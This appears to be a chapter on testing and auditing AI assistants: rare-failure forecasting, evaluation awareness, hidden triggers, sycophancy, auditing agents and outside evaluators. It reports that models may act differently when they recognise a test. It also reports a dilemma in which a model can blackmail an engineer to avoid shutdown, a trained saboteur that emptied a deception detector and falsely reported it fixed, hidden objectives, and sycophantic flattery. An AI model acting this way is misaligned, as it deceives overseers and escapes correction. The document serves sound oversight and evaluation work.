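An LLM judge decided which answers were harmful. If it wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000, about 63 per cent of requests would get at least one false alarm. Olmo's low figure suggests that false alarms were rarer than that, at least for its answers, but they may still account for part of the increase.

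### Forecasting from the riskiest requests

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that are too rare to appear in a small test. They use the probability that a given request will produce a particular harmful output. They can calculate this even if the output never appears, because the model assigns a probability to every possible sentence. Their method has four steps:

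1. Calculate this probability, *p*, for each of several hundred requests.
2. Keep the ten requests with the highest values.
3. Convert each *p* to a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and plot the scores against the logarithm of how rare such a high score is in the sample.
4. Fit a straight line and extend it to a larger number of requests.

The line comes from extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that studies the largest values in a sample. It implies that each tenfold increase in the number of requests multiplies ln *p* for the riskiest request by the same factor. In this invented example, the factor is three quarters:

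| Number of requests | Failure probability of the riskiest one | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 in 100 million (10⁻⁸) | Measured |
| 1,000 | 1 in 1 million (10⁻⁶) | Measured |
| 10,000 | 1 in 32,000 (10⁻⁴·⁵) | Forecast |
| 100,000 | 1 in 2,400 (10⁻³·⁴) | Forecast |
| 1,000,000 | 1 in 340 (10⁻²·⁵) | Forecast |

Jones and colleagues tested the method on requests for instructions on making 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. They used samples of 100 to 1,000 requests to forecast the highest probability among 10,000 to 90,000 requests. The forecast was within a factor of ten of the actual value in 72 per cent of cases, but some misses were much larger, and the average error was a factor of about 50. The method underestimated the risk in 34 per cent of cases, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler method that fitted a curve to all the requests. Underestimates are more dangerous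 than overestimates because they make a system look safer than it is.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one fixed sentence, although a model can word the same instructions in many ways. A smaller experiment counted any answer that contained a key word. Its forecasts of whether at least one request would succeed in more than half its runs were correct 75 per cent of the time.

The forecasts assume that future requests come from the same distribution as the test requests. Attackers who adapt to the model violate this assumption, and so do ordinary customers who find new uses for it. The line is fitted to only ten requests, so an unusual sample can change its slope. Jones and colleagues checked forecasts for at most 1,000 times as many requests as they had tested. They expect the method to work for billions of requests but have not shown this.

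### Making rare failures common

Importance sampling measures a rare failure by making it more common and then correcting for the change. The tester alters a copy of the model so that it fails more often, samples *k* answers from the copy, and calculates:

estimated failure rate = (1/*k*) Σ *h*(*x*ᵢ) × *p*(*x*ᵢ)/*q*(*x*ᵢ)

Here *h* is 1 for a harmful answer and 0 for any other, *p* is the probability of the answer under the original model, and *q* is its probability under the altered copy. Suppose the original gives a certain harmful answer once in 10,000 runs and the copy gives it once in five. Each harmful answer from the copy counts as 0.0001/0.2, or 0.0005. In 500 runs, the copy produces about 100 of them, which add up to 0.05. Dividing by 500 gives the true rate of 0.0001. In 500 runs of the original, the tester would have a 5 per cent chance of seeing the answer even once.

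Angell and colleagues made unsafe copies by changing a model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Their estimates matched those from ordinary sampling but needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers. Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, changed the model's weights instead and measured much rarer events, down to one in a billion. For events rarer than 1 in 10 million, such as certain tokens appearing in the output, their method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling. On the smaller of their two models, 95 per cent of the estimates for these events were typically within a factor of about 16 of the truth, which is accurate enough to distinguish one in a million from one in a billion. Both models were small, with about 120 million and 2.6 billion parameters.

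The altered copy may produce one kind of failure and miss others. If the original can recommend a cracked kettle in three ways and the copy almost always uses the first, the estimate will usually be too low. Yang and colleagues call this under-coverage. A few answers that use the other two ways would correct the estimate, but the sample may not contain any.

Liu and colleagues estimate the probability of rare events without altering the model. They start many answers at once, pause at intervals, and sort the unfinished answers into groups. They then copy answers in rare groups, drop some from common ones, and adjust the weights so that each group's total probability stays the same. The estimate is correct on average over many repetitions, however they form the groups, but a single estimate of zero does not rule out the event. With random grouping, 91 per cent of runs gave an estimate of zero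 for an event with a probability of about 1 in 80,000. The best groupings, which used the model's internal activations, needed about half as many samples as ordinary testing.

An estimate of zero can also come from a failed search. In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) studied how often random inputs make very small models choose a particular token. They used more than 4 billion runs for each kind of input to measure the true probabilities, which were between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in a billion. Methods that searched for inputs that trigger the rarest tokens often found none and estimated the probability as zero. Another method avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, which they consider the better error when a missed failure would be catastrophic.

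A statistical guarantee may also limit error in only one direction. *SCARCE* (Wang, Dong and colleagues, 2026) estimates the probability of a rare failure by breaking it into a series of more common steps and multiplying their probabilities. Its theorem limits how far the estimate can exceed the true probability, but a company that wants to show its system is safe needs a limit on how far the estimate can fall below the true probability.

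All these methods require someone to define the failure in advance. The methods of Angell, Yang and Liu and their colleagues also estimate the risk for one prompt at a time. The two methods that alter the model need its weights, which the shop doesn't have if it rents the model from a provider.

### Recognising a test

All these calculations depend on the assistant treating test requests and customers' requests alike. A model may be able to tell them apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness.

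Williams and colleagues studied whether GPT-5.2 recognises when it is being tested. They collected records of the model at work in real conversations, simulated deployments and traditional tests. They then gave each record to a separate copy of GPT-5.2 and asked whether the record came from real use or a test. Other graders checked the model's reasoning for statements that it was in an alignment test (a test of whether it behaves as intended) and for any thoughts about how someone might grade or monitor it.

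| Source of the records | Labelled a test when asked | Reasoning mentions an alignment test | Reasoning mentions grading or monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real conversations | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Simulated deployment | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for cheating on tasks | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (programming) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
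| AIME (mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

For each traditional test, including two not in the table, the detector labelled 98.9 to 100 per cent of records as tests. Its reasoning suggests it relied mainly on obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to create a file called solution.py. The real conversations it mistook for tests often involved homework or users trying out the model.

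The first column shows how well the model can recognise a test when asked. The other two show how often it brings up being tested without being asked, which is much less common. The mathematics problems were almost always recognisable as a test, but the model seldom mentioned grading while solving them.

A model may also distinguish tests from real use without saying so. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that all six open models it examined represented tests and real use differently in some of their layers. Counting how often a model mentions being tested in its written reasoning can therefore underestimate its awareness.

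Given these figures, a model that behaved well only when it recognised a test would pass almost every traditional test but could misbehave in about 95 per cent of real conversations. The figures do not show that GPT-5.2 does this.

### Whether recognition changes behaviour

In *Steering Evaluation-Aware Language Models to Act like They Are Deployed*, researchers trained a model to add type hints, a harmless kind of annotation in Python code, during tests but not in real use. By altering its activations, they could make it behave in tests as it did in use. The experiment shows that a model can behave differently when tested, but not how often this happens without deliberate training.

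Evidence from ordinary models is mixed. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) describes how o3, a reasoning model, sometimes wrote that a task looked like a test of alignment. Earlier experiments showed that such thoughts affected how often it misbehaved. During one stage of o3's training, the share of its answers on alignment tests that contained these statements rose from 2 to 20.6 per cent, although that stage included no alignment training. But in a test of whether the model would lie to a safety board, its reasoning about oversight increased while its rate of misbehaviour ended close to where it started.

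Another of OpenAI's tests checks whether the model falsifies a log. Between that stage and the released version, misbehaviour on this test fell from 95.2 to 0.7 per cent, and reasoning about grading or oversight fell from 54.9 to 2.7 per cent. OpenAI cannot yet tell whether the model learned to behave well for good reasons or learned to stop writing down its thoughts about oversight.

*The Hawthorne Effect in Reasoning Models* (2025) found that test awareness changed safety behaviour in opposite directions and by different amounts across models. The model's belief about the test's purpose may also matter. *Not All Eval-Awareness Is Equal* (2026) found that models tended to comply with requests more when they believed a task was testing their capabilities, and less when they showed another kind of awareness. These are correlations, so the wording of the prompts could be influencing both the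 belief and the behaviour.

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) points out that altering a model's activations to suppress its awareness of being tested may also directly affect the parts of the model that produce refusals. If the model then refuses less, the researcher cannot tell whether this is because it stopped recognising the test or because the alteration directly made it less inclined to refuse.

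The effect varies too much for the shop to correct a test score by subtracting a fixed amount for evaluation awareness. The shop can make its tests harder to recognise by using past customers' messages, with personal details changed, instead of a dummy order from "Test Customer" for "Product 1".

### Training on the test

A test can also lose its value because developers train the model to pass it. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) studied this with tests that put Anthropic's models in fictional dilemmas. In one, the model can blackmail an engineer to avoid a shutdown.

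Researchers wrote thousands of dilemmas similar to those in a set of misbehaviour tests, and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which the assistant behaved well. The model's average rate of misbehaviour on three of the tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent. When the examples also explained the ethical reasons for the assistant's choice, the rate fell to about 3 per cent, and a larger set of these examples reduced it to about 1 per cent. But training on these test-like cases did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which covered other situations.

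A different kind of training generalised better. Kutasov and colleagues wrote conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the assistant gives careful advice. The model did as well on the tests after training on 3 million tokens of these conversations as it did after training on 85 million tokens of test-like examples, and it did better on an older version of the audit.

Released models showed a similar pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic had trained on test-like dilemmas, had a blackmail rate near zero. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had no such training. The models differed in other ways too, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments.

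A blackmail test is informative because a model that fails it probably misbehaves in other situations too. Training the model on similar cases can stop it failing the test without fixing its behaviour elsewhere. Kutasov and colleagues warn that developers then lose a way of detecting the wider problem. They still consider such training sensible for a narrow fault, such as one trick for getting round a model's rules, because the test then covers nearly the whole problem.

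When the shop rewrites the assistant's instructions to fix failed cases, it can keep a second set of cases hidden from its engineers and use that set only to judge finished versions. If the engineers repeatedly revise the instructions until the hidden cases pass, they are fitting the instructions to those cases too, and the shop needs new ones.

### Unknown triggers

The hardest failures to find are those that occur only under a specific condition, called a trigger, that the tester does not know. If the trigger is a sequence of four words from a vocabulary of 10,000, there are 10¹⁶ possible sequences. A billion test messages that each contain 100 different sequences cover at most 10¹¹ of them, so the tester has at most a 1 in 100,000 chance of including the trigger. A longer trigger makes the chance smaller.

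Suppose one assistant never fails and another fails only when it meets a particular trigger, but they otherwise behave identically. Any set of tests without the trigger will produce the same results for both. A clean record on those tests is therefore no evidence that an assistant is the first kind rather than the second, even if the grading is perfect.

A program can search for the trigger only if something guides it, such as the assistant failing slightly more often on messages that resemble the trigger. An assistant that behaves normally until the whole trigger is present provides no such signal in its answers. The searches that Parulekar and Liu tested often found nothing even on very small models, where nobody had hidden anything.

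Live traffic can't rule out a hidden trigger either. If a system has sent customers 30 million replies without a failure, the rule of three gives 95% confidence that ordinary messages cause the failure less than once in 10 million replies. But someone who knows the trigger can cause the failure on the first attempt, however rare it is in ordinary traffic.

A trigger can be a condition that nobody planted, rather than a phrase. For example, the Claude Code caching bug occurred only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour. Engineers can list such conditions, including long conversations, unusual dates and rare products, and test each one and some combinations, but these tests can miss triggers that nobody thought to list.

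The trigger could also be the model's belief that nobody is watching. OpenAI gives the example of a model that works with sensitive data, concludes that nobody is likely to log its actions, and therefore behaves differently. A test cannot reproduce that belief if the model recognises that it is being tested.

The refund limit in the payment service would still block an overpayment, whatever triggered it, but it would not block a false assurance that a cracked kettle is safe.

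## What human audit adds and where it fails

### The GPT-4o sycophancy release

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update that made GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model, sycophantic. The updated model flattered users and also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the update got through a review that included automated tests and human testers.

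The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial on its own. One of them added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals in the model's training. Users sometimes rate more agreeable replies higher. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, automated tests of mathematics, coding, chat and personality generally looked good, as did ratings and usage in an A/B test, where a small number of users tried the new version. Some experienced testers who talked to the model said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. Their instructions did not mention sycophancy, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. None of the tests used to decide whether a model is ready for release measured sycophancy either. Yet OpenAI had been discussing the risk of sycophancy for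 some time, and its published rules for model behaviour, the Model Spec, discourage it.

OpenAI had to choose between good metrics and a few testers' impressions, and it went with the metrics.

| Date in 2025 | Event |
|---|---|
| Thursday 24 April | The release begins |
| Friday 25 April | The release is complete, and OpenAI starts two days of monitoring |
| Sunday 27 April | OpenAI concludes that the behaviour is unacceptable and edits the system prompt late at night to reduce it |
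| Monday 28 April | OpenAI begins to restore the earlier version, which takes about 24 hours |
| Friday 2 May | OpenAI publishes its detailed account |

About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so even a few days of exposure affected many people.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it seemed. It relied partly on users' ratings, and training had already rewarded the model for replies that users rate highly, so a model that had learned to flatter users would do well in both.

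OpenAI now says that releasing the update was the wrong decision and that the testers had noticed a blind spot in its metrics. But it does not say how often testers feel uneasy about updates that turn out to be fine. If they always do, blocking a release whenever a tester is uneasy would block every release.

OpenAI promised several changes:

- It will treat problems such as deception, unreliability and an unsuitable personality as reasons to block a release, even if the evidence is only qualitative and the A/B test looks good.
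- It will give hands-on testing more weight in the final decision.
- It will add tests for sycophancy and improve its other automated tests and A/B tests.
- It will sometimes let volunteers try a new version before the release.
- It will announce even small updates and list their known limitations.

### The tasks of an audit

An auditor first has to decide what to test. One simple method is to compare the company's written requirements with its list of checks and mark every requirement that has no check. At OpenAI, this would have exposed the missing test for sycophancy. At the shop, the refund policy may say that customers must stop using a cracked kettle, while all 200 stored cases test only the refund decision and the amount.

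Auditors also look for failures that nobody has named. They read whole conversations and write down anything that seems strange, without using a form. This is how employees and users noticed that GPT-5 models kept mentioning goblins.

An impression such as "slightly off" is hard to weigh against a metric, but a blind comparison can turn it into evidence. The shop could show a tester 40 pairs of replies, each with one reply from the old version and one from the new, unlabelled and in random order, and ask which is more flattering. If the versions are equally flattering, the tester should pick the new one about 20 times, and would pick it 28 or more times in fewer than 1 in 100 such experiments.

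People still disagree about some cases after everyone has read them. Suppose a kettle arrives with a cracked lid, and one employee would refund $8 for a new lid while another would refund the full $40. Whoever is responsible for the refund policy has to decide, and should then add the decision to the policy so that the next grader, human or model, doesn't have to guess.

People also need to audit the oracles. They have to provide the labels used to measure how often an LLM judge errs and reread the stored answers in the regression suite. If the shop extends its returns period from 30 to 60 days, a stored "refuse" for a purchase made 45 days ago becomes wrong, and the nightly suite will mark the assistant's correct answer as a failure.

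Finally, an auditor has to find out whether alerts work and whether anybody acts on them. *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur* (Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues, 2026) gives an example of how alerts can fail. Anthropic researchers had deliberately trained a model to sabotage the company. In a simulated task, they asked it to fix a crashing program that searches other models' output for signs of deception. The model replaced the program's lists of warning signs with empty ones and reported that it had fixed the problem. A liveness check would probably have passed the altered program, since nothing was left to make it crash, even though the program would never have raised an alarm.

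An auditor can expose such a fault by planting a known failure. At the shop, a dummy customer reports a crack in the base of a kettle, and the auditor inserts a prepared reply saying the kettle is safe. The auditor then records whether the judge flags the reply, whether the alert reaches the right employee, and what that employee does. The employees should not know when the test will happen.

If auditors catch 17 of 20 planted failures, their estimated detection rate is 85 per cent, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of about 62 to 97 per cent. This estimate applies only to failures like the planted ones, so a test that plants only obvious mistakes will overstate how well auditors detect subtler ones.

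### How much reading can find

If a behaviour occurs in a share *p* of conversations, a random sample of *n* contains at least one example with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A reader who spends two minutes on each conversation needs almost seven hours to read 200 and about 67 hours to read 2,000.

| How common the behaviour is | Chance that 200 conversations include it | Chance that 2,000 include it |
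|---|---|---|
| 1% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| 0.1% | 18% | 86% |
| 0.01% | 2% | 18% |

For a sample to have a 95 per cent chance of including a behaviour that occurs in 0.01 per cent of conversations, auditors would need to read about 30,000 conversations, which would take about 1,000 hours.

These figures assume that the reader recognises every example. If a reader notices only 70 per cent of them, the chance of finding a 1 per cent behaviour in 200 conversations falls from 87 to 75 per cent. A reader may also dismiss a single example as a harmless oddity. If they need to see three before suspecting a pattern, the chance of detecting the behaviour is about 32 per cent, even if they recognise every example.

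Reading random conversations is therefore a good way to find common problems that nobody has thought of, but a poor way to find rare problems or failures that a judge missed. In the earlier example, the judge passed 20 real failures along with 97,902 acceptable replies. An employee who reads 200 of the passed replies at random has about a 4 per cent chance of finding any of the 20.

### Stratified sampling

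Stratified sampling makes better use of the same reading time. The auditor divides the conversations into groups, called strata, and draws a random sample from each, taking a larger share from groups where failures are more likely or more harmful. Suppose the shop has 100,000 replies from one month and time to read 200:

| Group | Replies in the month | Replies read | Failures found | Estimated failures in the group |
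|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reports of shocks, smoke or cracks | 500 | 100 | 5 | 25 |
| Refunds above $200 | 1,500 | 50 | 1 | 30 |
| Everything else | 98,000 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

A simple random sample of 200 replies would contain, on average, only one about a shock, smoke or a crack. Here, the auditor reads 100 such replies and finds five failures.

To estimate the overall rate, the auditor has to weight each group by its size. That gives 55 failures in 100,000 replies, or 0.055 per cent. Dividing the six failures by the 200 replies would give 3 per cent, about 55 times too high.

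This leaves the auditor knowing less about the largest group, the ordinary replies. By the rule of three, 50 replies without a failure are compatible with a failure rate of up to 6 per cent, or 5,880 failures among the 98,000 ordinary replies. An auditor who also wants to know about ordinary replies must read more of them.

The groups also reflect what someone already suspects. If the assistant gives dangerous advice about gift sets because the product description is wrong, none of the three groups will lead the auditor to it. It is therefore worth reserving part of the reading time for conversations drawn at random from all traffic.

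### Errors of human reviewers

People often disagree about the same output. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022), Ouyang, Wu and colleagues at OpenAI reported that the people hired to compare model outputs agreed with one another about 73 per cent of the time. The Thai bar examiners split in a similar way on points the grading rules did not cover. If only one employee labels each reply, the shop cannot tell which labels another employee would have reversed. Having two employees label the same replies separately reveals their disagreements, which show where the policy is unclear.

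Reviewers also miss problems because they rarely find any. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, asked people to look for tools in cluttered images. People missed 7 per cent of the tools when half the images contained one, and 30 per cent when only 1 per cent did. Fatigue makes this worse. In experiments in the 1940s, Mackworth found that people watching for rare signals began to miss more of them within half an hour.

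These experiments tested vision rather than reading, so the exact rates may not apply to the shop. But the shop's failures are even rarer, at one reply in 1,000. Airports counter the problem by adding artificial images of weapons to the X-ray pictures that security staff inspect. The shop could likewise plant failures among the replies to keep readers alert and measure how much they miss.

An automated verdict can mislead a reviewer who sees it first. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, Dratsch, Chen and colleagues (2023) had 27 radiologists grade breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, some of them deliberately wrong.

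| Radiologists' experience | Right when the suggestion was right | Right when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Little | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Extensive | 82% | 45% |

Even the most experienced radiologists were wrong more than half the time after a wrong suggestion. An employee at the shop who reads only flagged replies may develop the opposite habit and dismiss flags without much thought, because fewer than 4 per cent of them are real failures. The shop can reduce both effects by mixing flagged and passed replies in one list and hiding the judge's verdict until the employee has decided.

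Comparing the findings of two independent readers can also help estimate how many failures both missed. Suppose Anna and Ben read the same replies. Anna finds 12 failures, Ben finds 10, and eight are the same. Ben found eight of Anna's 12, or two thirds. If he finds two thirds of all failures, there are 10 ÷ (2/3) = 15 in total. Together they found 14, so about one remains. The estimate is too low if some failures are hard for everybody to see. For example, Anthropic's code reviewers all missed the Claude Code caching bug, so comparing their findings would not have revealed it.

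### Automated auditing agents

AI agents can already do much of this reading. Their advantage over people is greatest when there is a lot to read, because an agent can go through 100,000 replies without getting tired.

In July 2025, Anthropic researchers presented three such agents in *Building and Evaluating Alignment Auditing Agents*. One holds hundreds of probing conversations with a model at once, and it uncovered seven of ten behaviours that researchers had planted in test models. Another writes evaluations, 88 per cent of which measured what they were meant to. The third investigates a model to find a hidden flaw.

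The researchers tried this investigator agent on a problem that human teams had already attempted. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025), Marks, Treutlein and colleagues had trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and given four teams up to three days to find it. The three teams that could examine the model's weights and training data succeeded, while the fourth, which could only talk to the model, failed. The agent found the objective in 13 per cent of its attempts, and in 42 per cent when the researchers combined the findings of many separate investigations. A single agent was far less reliable than a well-equipped team, though each attempt takes much less human time.

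Treutlein and colleagues published a closer comparison in January 2026. They trained three models to sabotage Anthropic's work, then tested whether Anthropic's usual pre-release audit could distinguish them from two harmless models. They did not train the three models to hide the sabotage. An automated agent produced about 2,100 test conversations from about 700 starting instructions, graded them and wrote a report on each model. Samuel Bowman, who has a similar role in Anthropic's real audits, had two hours to read the results without knowing which model was which.

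Bowman correctly identified all three saboteurs and both harmless models. He put the probability that a model was trying to sabotage the company above 97 per cent for each saboteur and below 50 per cent for each harmless model. The agent's own reports and average scores exposed only one saboteur.

The agent's summaries and scores for single conversations almost always identified the sabotage correctly, but this evidence was lost when it combined thousands of them. If, hypothetically, ten of 2,100 conversations scored 10 for misbehaviour and the rest scored 2, the average would be 2.04, almost the same as 2. Bowman found the sabotage by reading the conversations with the highest scores. One of the most useful scores was for bizarre behaviour.

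Treutlein and colleagues conclude that the audit still needed a human, but their finding concerns one system, and engineers could probably repair its fault, for instance by having the agent report its most alarming conversations along with the averages. The researchers also point out that the agent would have succeeded alone if the harmless models had behaved as well as Anthropic's released ones, because the saboteurs' scores would have stood out. Models have improved a great deal since. A newer Claude model found the caching bug that human reviewers had missed, and GPT-6 Astra can match experts at scoring research ideas.

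It is less clear how well auditing agents deal with models that hide their behaviour. Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026), in *AuditBench*, built 56 models with hidden behaviours and trained them not to confess. Their investigating agent did best with tools that used other models to write varied prompts. Its success depended heavily on how the researchers planted the behaviour. Models that learned it from invented documents were easier to audit than those that learned it from demonstrations, and stronger training against confession also made auditing harder. A company that tests its auditing agent on easy planted behaviours could therefore overestimate how many real hidden behaviours the agent would find.

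Human auditors have the same difficulty. Bowman missed some of the evidence in his two hours. For example, when prompted with "The next time I'm deployed", one of the saboteurs continued with a plan to insert security weaknesses into Anthropic's code. Neither Bowman nor the agent faced a model that recognised the audit and behaved well until it was over.

Given these results, it makes sense for the shop to have an agent read every reply and rank the replies by how alarming or strange they are. An employee then reads the top 100, and another 100 at random because the agent may give a low rank to a failure it does not recognise. If planted failures and human labels show over time that the agent misses fewer failures than the employees do, the shop can move more of the reading to the agent.

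### Outside evaluators inside AI companies

An employee who audits a release may have to argue against colleagues who want it to go ahead, and the public sees only what the company decides to publish. Outside evaluators are more independent but usually know less. For example, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's August 2026 risk report and say in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* that they worked only from the company's internal version. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but did neither.

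Both Anthropic and OpenAI announced closer access for outsiders in late 2026. On 15 October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) described "employee-like access" for a team from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models. Anthropic says it cannot publish everything relevant to safety because some of it is commercially sensitive or could help malicious people, so it wants outsiders to examine the material and report their conclusions. Six METR employees have company equipment and office space, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their findings, but it can require them to remove information in predefined categories, and it decides what belongs in those categories.

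METR's assessment of how far AI is speeding up Anthropic's research, published on 5 November, shows how much such removals can matter. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026) states that METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic's stated reason was that this information could help other developers move faster. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, quotes METR's comment that readers had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".

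The access was still useful. Anthropic had told the public in August that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR saw the private report, in which the central estimate was just below two, and calculated a factor of 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. The public statement was accurate, so a program comparing it with the private figure would have passed it, and it took a person to notice that it gave the wrong impression.

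OpenAI followed on 16 November with OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which names four organisations. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, sets out their assignments:

| Organisation | What it examines | Some of the terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would detect it | Six people for four months, with two public reports |
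| METR | Misbehaviour that OpenAI's tests and monitors may have missed in its largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards | METR sets its own priorities within an agreed scope |
| Transluce | How well OpenAI's internal tests capture deception, manipulation and cheating for reward | Six weeks, with no payment from OpenAI |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though Goodfire will also publish findings |

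Three of these assignments are audits of the checks themselves. METR, for example, will look for failures in training records that OpenAI's monitors have already processed, which is similar to reading replies that a judge has passed.

OpenAI can ask Apollo Research to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but it cannot ask for a finding to be removed merely because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes the right to explain such limits publicly as an essential part of the agreement. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* lists similar conditions and a stricter one that bars Transluce from publishing results about models OpenAI uses only internally. A committee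 of the OpenAI Foundation's board will get the complete version. OpenAI must also approve the staff Transluce sends.

Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI also wants time to fix what assessors find before they publish it. That is reasonable for a security weakness that others could exploit, but it means the public may learn of a failure only after it no longer matters.

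Critics object that OpenAI promised more access. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised evaluators "employee-like access", but Transluce says its own access is not comparable. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx of the safety research group Nightingale says the assignments are very narrow and only two of the organisations seem able to talk to employees. None can read the company's internal messages. She considers conversations with employees important because they "help you find your blind spots". This fits the sycophancy case, where the most useful evidence was an impression that some testers had mentioned to colleagues. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

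Even with better access, auditors would face other difficulties. Ajeya Cotra, who writes about risks from advanced AI, argues in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that it is too early to talk of "verifying" and "auditing". Companies seldom make precise safety claims that an outsider could confirm or refute, and there is no settled way to measure whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that there are no standards for what evaluators should see or how they should report, and no settled way to pay them.

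### Duties under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires some monitoring and human oversight of "high-risk" systems, such as those that help select job applicants or assess creditworthiness. Developers must follow a documented plan to collect and analyse performance data for as long as a system is in use. They must also report serious incidents to the authorities, normally within 15 days.

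Under the Act, the developer must design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. Those people must be able to understand its limits, override its output, stop it and stay aware of "automation bias", the tendency that the radiologists showed. Organisations that use the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

These duties were due to apply to stand-alone systems from 2 August 2026 and to AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027. In May 2026, negotiators for the European Parliament and the member states agreed to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Since 2 August 2025, developers of the most capable general-purpose models have had separate duties to test their models, including with simulated attacks, and to report serious incidents.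 The European Commission has been able to enforce these requirements since August 2026.

The Act does not list deciding on kettle refunds as a high-risk use, so the shop can choose how many of the assistant's replies its employees read.
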